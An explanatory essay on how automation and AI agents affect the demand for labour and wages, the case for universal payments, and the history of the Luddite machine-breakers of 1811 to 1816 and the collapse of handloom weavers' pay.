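# The Luddites, fears of job loss to AI, and proposals for universal payments

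## How machines can raise or lower the demand for workers

Labour-saving technology, or automation, is any machine or program that does tasks employers used to pay people to do. Workers have fought it for centuries. Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites, a movement of English textile workers, smashed machines in workshops and mills. In 1830 farm labourers across southern England broke threshing machines, which separated grain from the harvested crop and took away much of the paid winter work in villages. The newest labour-saving technology is the AI agent, a program that does multi-step jobs on a computer with little supervision, such as fixing a software fault or settling a customer's complaint. All these technologies raise the question of what happens to the people whose tasks they take over.

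*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 52 per cent of US workers said they were worried about what AI would do to their jobs. Economists have disagreed for two hundred years about whether machines raise or lower the demand for workers, largely because machines push it in both directions at once. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, changed his mind on the question in 1821.

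### The task view of work

Most machines take over only part of a job. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) traced what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations listed in the 1950 US census. Some, such as boarding-house keeper, had disappeared because customers stopped wanting the service. Others, such as telegraph operator, had been made obsolete by a different technology. Only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation.

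Economists therefore treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask whether a person or a machine does each one. The best-known version of this model is by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who traced how new technology moves tasks between people and machines in a 2019 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Their framework describes three effects of new technology, and a firm that wires office buildings can illustrate all three. The example is adapted from Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, with invented numbers.

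Suppose the firm wires 1,000 buildings a year and each takes ten hours of an electrician's time, so it needs 10,000 hours of labour. It then buys a robot to lay the cable, a task that used to take four of the ten hours. The firm now needs only 6,000 hours of labour to wire the same 1,000 buildings. The loss of 4,000 hours is the displacement effect, the fall in demand for labour when a machine takes over a task.

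Wiring is now cheaper, so customers order more of it. If orders rise to 1,500 buildings, the six hours of human work left in each add up to 9,000 hours. The 3,000 hours regained come from the productivity effect, the rise in demand for labour when cheaper production expands output and spending. Some of this effect occurs in other industries, because customers who save money on wiring spend it elsewhere.

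Finally, technology creates new kinds of work. Fibre-optic cable and lighting that responds to whether a room is occupied both need people to plan, install and maintain them. If this work adds an hour per building, the firm needs another 1,500 hours, for a total of 10,500, slightly more than it started with. Economists use the term "reinstatement effect" for the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. The model also allows demand for labour to fall. If orders had risen only to 1,100 buildings and no new tasks had appeared, the firm would need 6,600 hours, about a third fewer than it started with.

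When machines first spun cotton, the productivity effect was strong enough to absorb displaced workers. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by around 1795. The machines displaced many people who spun at home, but they also made yarn cheap and plentiful, which increased the demand for weavers. Weaving was still done by hand and was easy to learn, so thousands took it up, including many former spinners.

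The evidence for the reinstatement effect covers a longer period. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 held jobs in specialities that did not exist in 1940, according to research that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite. But a new job title can cover old and easily learned work. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, the vast majority in warehousing and delivery, at the usual wages for such work. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* explains that work requiring new expertise pays a premium because few people have that expertise yet.

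The balance between the effects can also shift over time. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment over the three decades before their article to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They infer this from industry data, without observing individual tasks, so how much they attribute to each cause depends on their model. Even people who think AI could restore the balance disagree about whether it will. Acemoglu sees great potential for AI to create new tasks, but at a Hamilton Project event for the 2026 essay he warned that "this is not the direction that AI is going".

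### When lower prices create jobs

The number of workers the wiring firm needed depended on how many more buildings customers ordered once the price fell. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. At an elasticity of 2, a one per cent price cut raises sales by about two per cent; at 0.5, it raises them by about half a per cent.

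Bessen derives a rule from this. If each worker produces A units, strong competition pushes the price down to the labour cost of a unit, which is the wage divided by A. The number of workers the industry needs is the number of units customers buy at that price, divided by A. If the elasticity is a constant e, sales are proportional to A^e and employment is proportional to A^(e−1). So when a machine halves the labour in each unit, A doubles, the price halves, and employment changes by a factor of 2^(e−1).

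For an industry that starts with 100 workers making 100 units, the rule gives:

| Elasticity | Units sold after the price halves | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 |

The machine adds jobs in the industry if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and removes them if it is below 1. This calculation assumes that wages don't change, the machine costs nothing, and customers receive the whole saving. A monopolist who kept the old price would sell no more than before and need half the staff.

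In some industries, the elasticity of demand has fallen from above 1 to below 1. Bessen estimates that in the United States it fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Bessen calls these figures very rough, but they fit the history of employment. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more workers. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers in American broadwoven textiles fell from over 300,000 to 16,000, partly because of imports, especially from the mid-1990s.

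People value some uses of cloth more than others. When cloth is expensive, a family buys one set of clothes and little other cloth, so a price cut raises sales a lot. Once everyone has full wardrobes and curtains, a further cut raises sales very little. Faster technical change can therefore speed up job growth in a young industry and job losses in an old one, and the same industry can go through both.

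Bessen's rule holds only if people still do part of the work. If a machine does all of it, higher sales create no jobs. Bessen expected AI to automate occupations only partly for the next ten or twenty years, but he based this on the AI of 2019, and AI systems can now do far more of what a job involves.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a harsher case, a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for the same positions. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity is 1.5, by 0.7 points when it is 4 and by 0.3 points when it is 8. Bessen's rule predicts employment growth at all three values. The results differ because a firm in the simulation can fill its new positions with AI, so it has to expand much more before its human staff are safe. The exact numbers depend on the simulation's settings, but they are a good reason not to be reassured about AI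 agents by an elasticity just above 1.

### Why wages can fall while output per worker rises

Over the long run, pay has mostly risen with output per worker, but higher output per worker does not guarantee higher pay. Output per worker is an average, total output divided by the number of workers. The wage an employer will pay depends on marginal productivity, the extra output that one more worker would bring. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that automation widens the gap between these two measures.

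A warehouse might employ 100 people to ship 10,000 parcels a day. If the owner installs robots, keeps 20 people and ships 12,000, output per worker rises from 100 parcels a day to 600. But if the robots could handle another thousand parcels without help, a twenty-first person would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to compete for one. If many owners across the economy are in this position, wages can fall while productivity reaches a record high.

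The same point holds for national income. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of output. If output per worker rises by 10 per cent while labour's share drops from 60 to 50 per cent, the average wage falls by about 8 per cent. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a formal model of this in which more AI always raises output per worker, and the change in wages is the productivity effect minus the displacement effect. In that model, the gap between productivity and pay equals the loss in labour's share.

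Pay also depends on how scarce a skill is. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson compare air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000 a year in the United States, with school crossing guards, who earn around $40,000. Both jobs involve preventing collisions, but nearly any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, while a controller needs years of training. A machine that makes a scarce skill common can therefore lower pay without reducing the number of jobs. They give the hypothetical example of an AI tool that guides untrained people through aircraft repairs. Airlines might well hire more technicians, since each would get more done, but pay them less than the certified mechanics they used to need.

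### Jobs, displaced workers and the gains

Arguments about automation often become confused because one side is discussing total employment while the other is discussing the workers who lost their jobs, wages, or who receives the savings. A new machine can have a good effect on one of these and a bad effect on another.

Technological unemployment occurs when machines replace workers faster than new work appears. The British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), where he called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" on the way to living standards four to eight times as high within a century. By this definition, how fast a machine spreads matters as much as the machine itself. An invention that could cause a great deal of technological unemployment if it spread in five years may cause none if it spreads over fifty,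 because older workers retire and younger ones train for something else.

Workers who lose their jobs to machines can fare much worse than total employment figures suggest. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross studied the mechanisation of American telephone exchanges, which eliminated most operators' jobs, then a common occupation for young women. Cities adopted the new equipment at different times, so they could compare those that had switched with those that had not. Later generations of young women were just as likely to have work, because clerical and service jobs grew. But women who were already operators when their exchanges were mechanised were more likely, a decade later, to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working. Their research brief, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, notes that people in the 1920s and 1930s feared these openings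 for the young had gone for good, and that the fear proved misplaced.

Automation can also hurt people who never held the job. In the low-elasticity case of *Displacement Is Endogenous*, reduced hiring accounts for 13.0 of the 21.6 lost human jobs and layoffs for the other 8.6. Layoff counts miss people who leave school and find no opening, and those people may not know that automation contributed.

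Bargaining power partly determines who gains from new machines. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that when workers cannot bargain collectively or vote, even technology that favours labour may leave wages and conditions unchanged while the firm keeps the gains. Competition can pass some of the gains to customers, including displaced workers, through lower prices, but cheaper cloth does little to make up for a lost income.

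The most extreme case is AI that can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages as computing power kept growing. People could still earn money, but no more than the cost of the computing that could replace them. If the computing needed to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work cost $30, the bookkeeper could earn at most $30 an hour. The economy would keep growing as computing power increased, but wages would not keep up, so labour's share of income would shrink towards zero.

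Total wages in this model still end up no lower than before such AI existed. Restrepo argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the wider economy must pay them at least as much in total. The proof treats computing power and human skill as the only scarce resources. If land or energy is also scarce, the zone would have to compete with AI for it, and the guarantee fails. The guarantee also covers only total wages, so a particular skill can still lose much of its value. That loss can be abrupt if AI takes over the skill's last remaining task before anyone has had time to retrain.

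In an economy like that, most income would go to the owners of computers. Restrepo mentions sharing it through a universal income, or by treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. Proposals of this kind usually take one of three forms. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every member of a society, with no test of income or work. A guaranteed income is any scheme that keeps income above a set floor, whether or not everyone receives the payment, such as a negative income tax, whose payments shrink as a person earns more. A public wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund that can pay its returns to citizens. A government could use such a fund to finance either a UBI or a guaranteed income.

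## The Luddites, 1811 to 1816

Most of the textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 wanted their trades to carry on under the old rules, with a settled price for each piece of work and a compulsory seven-year apprenticeship. The machine-breakers did not ask for universal payments. In his History Today article *Yorkshire’s Luddites*, the historian Richard Jones traces the old rules back at least to the Statute of Artificers of 1563, which governed much of the market for skilled labour in England.

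By 1811 much of that protection was gone. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* notes that an act of 1799 banned trade unions and collective bargaining. In 1809 Parliament repealed the law against hiring unapprenticed workers in the woollen trades, which suited the master clothiers, who had long lobbied for measures to cut their costs. The historian Carl Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, treats the repeal as a turning point.

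The war with France made matters worse. *Writings of the Luddites* (Kevin Binfield, 2004) explains that the Orders in Council, which barred trade with Napoleonic France and its allies, cut British textile makers off from foreign customers. The hosiery trade had also just been through a boom and a bust. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, the Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, told the Commons in February 1812 that Nottingham manufacturers had taken on every hand and machine they could find when South America opened to British goods about four years earlier. He said they laid people off when that market began to fail two years later. Food prices rose at the same time. Katrina Navickas's *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural ‘Task–scapes’ in 1812* gives the average price of wheat in May 1812 as 126 shillings a quarter (eight bushels), double the 1790s average.

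### Framework knitters in the Midlands

The stocking frame, which Luddites broke in Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire, was a type of hand-worked knitting machine about two hundred years old. The framework knitters who smashed the frames also earned their living on them. Many worked at home or in small village workshops. They generally rented their frames, either from a hosier, the merchant who gave out the work and sold the stockings, or from an investor who had bought frames to let. A knitter lived on the price of the work minus the rent, so a hosier who owned the frame could reduce his income by lowering the price or raising the rent.

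The complaint about machinery concerned wide frames, which knitted broad sheets of fabric that workers cut up and sewed into stockings. A properly made stocking came off the frame in one piece. The "cut-ups" were cheap and shoddy, and the knitters believed they were ruining the trade's reputation. Making them also took less skill, so hosiers could give the work to women or to "colts", as the trade called people who had not served a seven-year apprenticeship. Some employers paid in goods instead of money. An MP for Nottingham told the Commons that a man on twenty shillings a week probably lost five of them this way, because masters overvalued the cloth, shoes and food they handed out.

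In the 1770s the knitters petitioned Parliament for a law to regulate wages and apprenticeship. When the bill failed, they wrecked some 300 frames belonging to Samuel Need, a hosier who had given evidence against them. In February 1811 they began with a less destructive tactic. At Arnold, a village near Nottingham, knitters broke into workshops and took the jack-wires, without which the frames would not work. They left the wires in local churches and offered to return them if the hosiers changed their conduct.

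The hosiers did not give way, and on 11 March a crowd filled Nottingham's market place to complain about pay and conditions. Magistrates dispersed the crowd, but that night some of them smashed about 60 frames in Arnold. After two weeks of further attacks, a public meeting condemned the violence and also resolved to restore the earlier piece rates, which calmed the knitters for a while.

Trade worsened in the autumn and the attacks resumed. On the night of 10 November a group stormed the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. One attacker died of a gunshot, but the others got in, broke every wide frame in the house and left the standard frames alone. Some later raiders also broke standard frames if the hosier paid low rates on them or employed women to work them. Ryder told the Commons that the Luddites had broken nearly 1,000 frames by February 1812.

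Luddites sent threatening letters in the name of Ned Ludd, or General Ludd. People in Leicestershire already used the name for a frame-breaker, after a Ned Lud who had supposedly smashed some stocking frames in 1779. A Nottingham newspaper printed the story in December 1811, but no independent evidence supports it. One document that reached the Home Office was addressed from "Ned Ludd's Office, Sherwood Forest", a joking reference to Robin Hood. The Midlands letters also made a serious claim to legal right. They used a lot of legal language, and one writer signed as solicitor to General Ludd.

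Hosiers and knitters negotiated in public that December, partly through the Nottingham newspapers, and reached some agreements. But not every employer kept to them, and the frame-breaking started again. In 1812 Gravener Henson, a leader of the Nottingham knitters, went back to Parliament with a bill against abuses in the trade. The Commons passed a version of it, but the Lords rejected it.

### Croppers in Yorkshire

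Croppers finished woollen cloth by trimming the raised nap, the fuzz on the surface, smooth with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. Two machines threatened this work, the gig mill, which raised the nap, and the shearing frame, which cut it. The result was poorer than a good cropper's work, but a much less skilled person could produce it. Wide frames still needed knitters, though fewer for each dozen stockings, while the shearing frame took over the task that defined the cropper's trade.

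A mid-sixteenth-century law from the reign of Edward VI banned gig mills, and the croppers wanted Parliament to uphold such protections. E. P. Thompson's chapter on the Luddites, available in French as Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Une armée de justiciers*, describes a decade of expensive appeals that failed. Wiltshire's shearmen, who did the same work, also failed when they tried in 1802 to prove in law that gig mills and shearing frames were a nuisance.

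Yorkshire's attacks began in earnest on 22 February 1812, around Huddersfield. In most of the early raids, between four and ten men came to a small workshop at night, and some broke the shearing frames while others kept watch. The raids reached Leeds in late March. Within a fortnight, according to Griffin, the Luddites had destroyed most of the frames outside the largest mills, or frightened the owners into disabling them.

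The large mills were the remaining targets. On 9 April about 300 people attacked Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury, near Wakefield, and wrecked the frames, the shears and the cloth. Two nights later between 130 and 150 men marched on Rawfolds Mill. Its owner, William Cartwright, had slept there for six weeks because he expected an attack. He had reinforced the doors, fitted spiked rollers and stored vitriol to pour on anyone who got in. Five soldiers and four of his workmen fired about 140 rounds in twenty minutes. The attackers broke nearly 300 windows but did not get through the door, and two of them died of their wounds.

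On 28 April four men ambushed William Horsfall, another hated mill owner, as he rode home from Huddersfield market, and shot him. He died two days later. Machine-breaking in Yorkshire then largely gave way to night raids for guns, and there were reports of secret oaths and military drill on the moors.

### Cotton workers in Lancashire and Cheshire

Around Manchester, the Luddites attacked power looms, which wove cotton cloth by steam in factories. Edmund Cartwright had patented the power loom in 1785, but manufacturers began to use it widely only in the early nineteenth century. Handloom weavers already faced severe competition from newcomers to their trade, and their wages would collapse in the following decades. They had asked lawfully and in large numbers for a minimum wage, and one petition supposedly carried more than 130,000 signatures. A select committee considered their grievances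 in 1808 but offered no substantial help. When weavers gathered in St George's Fields in Manchester, soldiers shot two of them dead and arrested thirty. A two-week strike then won the weavers a 20 per cent rise, which they lost in the slump of late 1810.

Mill owners in Stockport received threatening letters in February 1812. Attacks in the area needed a crowd, because the looms stood in large guarded buildings, and the crowds often came from food riots. On 13 April spinners from Stockport joined carters and coal miners from nearby villages in a food riot at Macclesfield. The next day the same people smashed the windows of a steam-powered factory at Edgley, and they later returned to break the looms. Later that month a crowd burned a mill at Westhoughton, near Bolton. Binfield has also found papers, overlooked by earlier historians, that place Luddites in the cotton spinning trade.

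The machine-breakers in this region are hard to separate from other angry people. Hungry families wanted cheaper bread, weavers wanted better rates, and political radicals wanted a different Parliament, but the same person could want all three.

### The troops, the Frame-Breaking Act and the trials

The government first responded by sending soldiers, putting 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry into Nottingham between 14 November and 9 December 1811. Ryder called this the largest force ever used against a local disturbance. Eric Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952) puts the number eventually deployed against the Luddites at 12,000, more than Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808. The soldiers caught very few people. Ryder attributed this partly to frame renting, since the knitters did not own the frames in their houses and often helped to break them.

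On 14 February 1812 Ryder asked the Commons for a bill to make frame-breaking punishable by death, and the House voted by 49 to 11 to let him bring it in. The existing law, from 1788, allowed transportation to a penal colony for up to fourteen years. Critics pointed out that nobody had yet been prosecuted under it. The lawyer Sir Samuel Romilly and others argued that the difficulty lay in finding witnesses, and that people who would not inform on a neighbour who faced transportation were unlikely to do so if he faced hanging. One MP suggested making tenants liable for the value of the frames in their houses, which would have given them a reason to protect the machines. Ministers refused even a committee of inquiry. According to Hansard, one supporter of the bill said at the second reading that peace would be "cheaply purchased by the forfeiture of a few lives".

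The poet Lord Byron, whose family seat was in Nottinghamshire, opposed the bill in his first speech to the House of Lords. He had just returned from the county, where frame-breakers had destroyed forty frames the night before he left. He asked the peers whether a starving man who had faced their bayonets would "be appalled by your gibbets". He argued that only absolute want could have driven an honest and industrious people to take such risks.

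Byron also argued that larger frames might have done the workmen no harm in good times, when the country could sell what they made. But with stockings rotting in warehouses and no prospect of exporting them, he said, a machine that let one man do the work of many threw the others out of work. Later in the debate, Hansard reports, the Lord Chancellor told the House that the new machines benefited the knitters. The Earl of Lauderdale, who disliked the bill, agreed and said that demand for labour always rose soon after an improvement in machinery. Both peers were relying on the productivity effect, but Byron had the stronger case because the war had shut out many of the customers who would have had to buy the extra stockings.

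The Lords voted by 32 to 17 against a short adjournment, and the bill became law on 20 March. Four days after his speech, Byron anonymously published a satire in the *Morning Chronicle*, *Ode to the Framers of the Frame Bill*, which proposed hanging the weavers "in clusters round each Manufactory".

Judges seem never to have based a death sentence on the new act, because they already had older capital laws to use. The trials, as History Today sets them out, went like this:

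| Court | Main charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nottingham, March 1812 | Frame-breaking | 9 tried, 7 transported |
| Lancaster, May 1812 | Food riot, arson, illegal oaths | 8 sentenced to death, 17 transported, 7 imprisoned, 20 acquitted |
| York, January 1813 | Horsfall's murder, the attack on Rawfolds, burglary and others | 17 hanged |

At York one of the four men who ambushed Horsfall testified against the other three, George Mellor, William Thorpe and Thomas Smith. The jury convicted them in twenty minutes, and they were hanged 36 hours later. Fourteen more men were hanged on the same scaffold on 16 January. Some of the York cases had little to do with Luddism, such as the theft of some banknotes, twelve shillings and some butter in July 1812. York and Lancaster together account for at most 25 hangings, and several of those men were food rioters or burglars, though some accounts put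 the number of Luddites hanged at 60 to 70.

In Lancashire the movement faded after the courts acquitted dozens of the accused and the government offered pardons to anyone who would swear loyalty. Parliament replaced the death penalty for frame-breaking with transportation for life at the end of 1813, but restored the death penalty in 1817. Midlands knitters broke frames again in 1814, and in Leicestershire in the autumn of 1816. Besides the soldiers and hangings, Binfield credits the decline to the end of the Orders in Council, some fall in food prices and some concessions by employers. He takes this as evidence that machinery was never the main cause of the anger.

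### Three readings of the movement

Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". He cited a century of earlier disputes in which weavers, coal miners and others destroyed property to force up wages, often successfully. In 1726 and 1727, West Country weavers broke into their masters' houses and cut up cloth in the looms. The dispute ended with Parliament sanctioning something close to a collective contract. For the Luddite years, he cited an 1814 letter from the town clerk of Nottingham. The clerk explained that knitters who owned their frames could put pressure on a firm with an ordinary strike. Most firms, however, controlled their workmen by renting out the frames, and the most effective way to coerce these firms was to smash the frames.

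This explains the Midlands well, because scattered knitters with no strike fund and no legal union could hardly have stopped production any other way. But Hobsbawm went too far when he wrote that the Midlands movement had nothing to do with new machinery, since the raiders at Bulwell picked out the wide frames. He did not claim that his phrase covered everyone. He treated hostility to labour-saving machines separately and thought it generally weaker than legend has it, but he counted the cloth finishers as an exception because they were skilled, organised and persistent.

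E. P. Thompson interpreted the movement politically. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) he set out to rescue "the Luddite cropper", among others, "from the enormous condescension of posterity", and he saw the Luddites as part of how English working people came to think of themselves as a class with interests opposed to those of their employers and rulers. He regarded 1811 and 1812 as the crisis point at which the state dropped its old protective laws and imposed the free market on people who did not want it. The order of events supports him, since workers in all three regions petitioned or negotiated before they broke anything, and the government answered with repeal, refusal or troops. His case for a revolutionary movement in the north is weaker, because it depends on reports of oaths, drilling and arms raids that often came from spies or frightened officials. Thompson knew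 this, but thought Lancashire attracted so many spies because so much really was going on there.

Navickas doubts that the Luddites were a step towards class consciousness, and her evidence shows how rumour could exaggerate a real threat. Matthew Tomlinson, a farmer near Wakefield, wrote in his diary in April 1812 that his neighbours were dismantling their threshing machines because they feared the Luddites, although he believed that no farm worker in the district was out of work. Horsfall was shot two nights after Tomlinson wrote a longer entry on the disturbances, and within a fortnight somebody burned a threshing machine a few miles away.

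Jones takes the most sceptical view. His study of the Yorkshire Luddites draws on trial documents, Home Office reports, parliamentary papers and oral testimonies. According to University of Cambridge (2012), he found that the movement never had more than a couple of thousand members in an industry that employed a million, and that most raids involved fewer than a dozen people. The croppers were an elite who felt that their apprenticeship entitled them to a living, and their quarrels were local. In History Today he compares them to guilds that looked after their own members at the expense of everyone else.

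The comparison has some merit. Luddites in the Midlands wanted to keep women and unapprenticed workers out of jobs that those people evidently wanted, and cheaper cloth did benefit people who were poorer than a cropper. But the number of Luddites is weaker evidence than Jones suggests. Frame-breakers risked transportation, and later death, so the number who took part is a poor measure of how many approved. Hobsbawm notes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, though many small masters must have known who had broken their frames. In Lancashire and Yorkshire, miners helped the Luddites even though they had no stake in the looms or the shears. And "privileged" describes the croppers far better than the knitters or the handloom weavers. The Nottingham MP who had complained about payment in goods said he had never seen so much misery as on his last visit to the town, though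 he was ready to support the bill if terror would work.

### What the Luddites won and lost

Hobsbawm argues that historians should judge such movements by whether they kept employers from cutting wages. By that standard the Midlands Luddites had some success. They got piece rates raised in the spring of 1811 and won further concessions the following winter, though individual hosiers kept refusing to go along with the others. They got no lasting law to protect those gains.

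Workers who wanted to stop a machine altogether managed at most to delay it. After the Wiltshire shearmen's campaign of 1802, most clothiers there left gig mills and shearing frames alone for several years. In 1816 petitioners recalled that Trowbridge had had none of these machines during the war and complained that their number was now "Increasing Every Day". Yorkshire's croppers cleared the machines from small workshops in a few weeks, but they could not take a defended mill, and the machines mattered most in the big mills. In Lancashire the factories survived, and weavers were still breaking power looms in 1826. A delay of ten years could be worth a great deal to someone near the end of working life, but much less to an apprentice.

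Jones argues that nobody should regret the Luddites' defeat, because the machines released labour for other industries and made clothing cheaper. That is a fair summary of the long run, but the gains went largely to other people, and many came decades later. Thompson's answer was that the Luddites' hopes were "valid in terms of their own experience", whatever happened afterwards. The two points are compatible, because a skilled man of forty in 1812 had good reason to resist the change even if it would make his grandchildren better off.

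The state sided firmly with the owners, though in earlier times it often had not. Explaining this change is central to *The Technology Trap* (2019) by Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford. He argues that through most of history rulers had little to gain from machines that replaced workers and much to fear from the riots that followed, so they often blocked the machines. According to tradition, Elizabeth I refused a patent for the stocking frame itself out of concern for her hand-knitters. Frey thinks two things changed in Britain. Merchants and manufacturers who profited from machines gained influence in Parliament, and competition with other countries made falling behind look more dangerous than unrest at home.

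The debates of 1812 fit this account. Lauderdale opposed the bill but shared the Lord Chancellor's faith in machinery. When MPs raised the payment of wages in goods, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Spencer Perceval, answered that masters and workmen were the best judges of their own interests. Opinion outside Parliament was more divided. Hobsbawm found that small masters often disliked the new machines as much as their workmen, because only the largest firms could afford them. Merchants in Rossendale passed resolutions against power looms some years before weavers smashed any, and local magistrates had sometimes sided with the workers. The innovators were a minority, but the central government backed them. From the 1790s it was fighting revolutionary France and saw riots as a step towards revolution at home.

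### How the word changed its meaning

In 1812 a Luddite was someone who broke frames in General Ludd's name. The modern sense, a person who hates or fears new technology, owes a good deal to the manufacturers who defeated the Luddites. Hobsbawm blames nineteenth-century writers on industry such as Edward Baines and Samuel Smiles, who exaggerated the riots because Manchester's manufacturers liked to think of themselves as heroes as well as businessmen. Later historians of trade unionism, who preferred orderly negotiation, treated machine-breaking as a blind reaction to misery. In 1950 a serious work of history still called Luddism a "pointless, frenzied, industrial Jacquerie" (a jacquerie is a peasant revolt). By then "Luddite" was losing its connection to textiles. C. P. Snow, a novelist and former scientist, said in his 1959 lecture *The Two Cultures* that literary intellectuals were "natural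 Luddites", meaning that they had never tried to understand the industrial revolution.

Some critics of technology have since adopted the name with pride. The French publishers of Thompson's chapter present the Luddites as fighters against enslavement to the machine. Binfield objects to this use of the name as much as to its use as an insult, because both treat a dispute about wages, apprenticeship and the quality of stockings as opposition to technology in general.

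## The handloom weavers' wages and Ricardo's change of mind

When Lancashire's Luddites attacked power looms in 1812, the machines wove only about 1 per cent of Britain's cotton cloth. By 1845 they wove 95 per cent, and the remaining handloom weavers, once well paid, lived close to subsistence. Weavers had gained from the earlier mechanisation of cotton spinning, and many economists concluded that new machinery would always be similarly painless. Ricardo thought much the same until 1821.

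### Two machines in one industry

Acemoglu and Johnson write that Samuel Crompton's spinning mule of 1780 cut the labour needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton from over 50,000 hours to 2,000, and that later mules cut it to a few hundred. Only hand weavers could weave all that yarn. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017) that their number rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 184,000 in 1806. Workers rioted against the spinning machines in 1779 and then gave up. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond thought this was because anyone the machines displaced soon found work in the growing trade.

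That was little comfort to the women who had spun wool, flax and cotton in cottages across England. Allen regards their loss of work as the first large-scale technological unemployment, and blames it for much of the poverty of farm labourers' families, who had relied on the wife's earnings. In the 1820s the writer William Cobbett passed through Cotswold villages where women and girls had spun for the blanket makers of Witney, and reported that the work had all gone.

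The weavers' high wages also helped to end their trade. Around 1770 they earned about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage. Between 1793 and 1817, on Allen's figures, they averaged about a third more than a building labourer, which gave manufacturers a strong reason to look for a substitute. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, averaged 35 picks (passes of the shuttle) a minute, against about 65 for a good hand weaver. But factory owners could run it for twelve to fourteen hours a day, and they paid the women who ran it less than a handloom weaver earned. A new machine for stiffening the yarn before weaving also let one weaver and an assistant tend two looms.

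Allen calculates that, with this extra machine, a power loom could break even at 33 picks a minute while weavers' pay was high. If weavers had still earned 70 per cent of a labourer's wage, it would have needed about 70 picks a minute, a speed nobody reached until shortly before 1822. These figures come from a model of one type of cloth, but the history of Irish linen offers some support. Ulster manufacturers could have used much the same looms in the 1840s but kept to hand weaving because labour was so cheap. They switched in the 1850s, after the Famine cut the workforce and pushed up wages.

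### How far the weavers' pay fell

Acemoglu and Johnson take their wage figures from George Henry Wood's 1910 statistical study of the cotton industry. Wood used pay records from the period to build separate yearly series for handloom weavers and factory workers from 1806 to 1862. A handloom weaver earned 240 pence a week in 1806 and 99 pence in 1820, while a factory worker's pay barely changed, from 121 pence to 124. Acemoglu and Johnson adjust these figures for the cost of living with a price index by Allen. After that adjustment, the weavers' pay more than halved in those fourteen years.

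The wage series is imprecise because manufacturers paid weavers by the piece. Earnings depended on how fast and how long each person worked, and piece rates varied between districts and within a single year. Weavers also seem to have worked longer as rates fell. In the good years some reportedly earned 40 shillings (480 pence) for a four-day week, while by the 1830s people described working fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week. If so, pay per hour fell even further than weekly pay. But the fall may also be overstated, because much of the evidence comes from official inquiries that the weavers had petitioned for, and they had a motive to exaggerate.

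Other sources suggest that exaggeration explains little of the fall. The Hammonds found similar reports from people with no sympathy for the workers. A parliamentary committee of 1835 worked out how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income would buy, and averaged the four amounts. The average was 281 pounds of food in 1797 to 1804 and 103 pounds in 1818 to 1825. Around Colne, in east Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, about 23 in 1820 and 12 in 1833.

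### Whether the power loom was to blame

An older economic history, *The Industrial Revolution*, rejects the idea that machinery caused the weavers' distress during the war years, because the power loom was "still in its infancy". Allen's figures for the spread of the loom bear this out:

| Year | Share of cloth from power looms | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 0% | Hundreds | 184,000 |
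| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |

On this rival account, too many people had taken up weaving. Plain cloth was easy to learn to weave and looms were cheap, so high pay drew in newcomers until wages fell. By 1808, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, cotton weavers were paid about half what they had been eight years earlier. New employers entered the trade too. A witness from the Bolton area told a committee that year that inexperienced manufacturers were sending goods to London and selling them below cost, which forced established firms to cut wages. War interrupted trade and supplies of raw cotton, but peace did little to help the weavers, because British spinners exported yarn for German manufacturers to weave.

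The timing supports this account for the first part of the fall. The Colne family's earnings dropped from 52 shillings to under 27 between 1814 and 1816, as the war ended. At that time there were still at least fifteen handloom weavers for every power loom. Power looms wove a tenth of the cloth in 1820, so they can hardly have caused most of the collapse of 1806 to 1820, although Acemoglu and Johnson connect the two.

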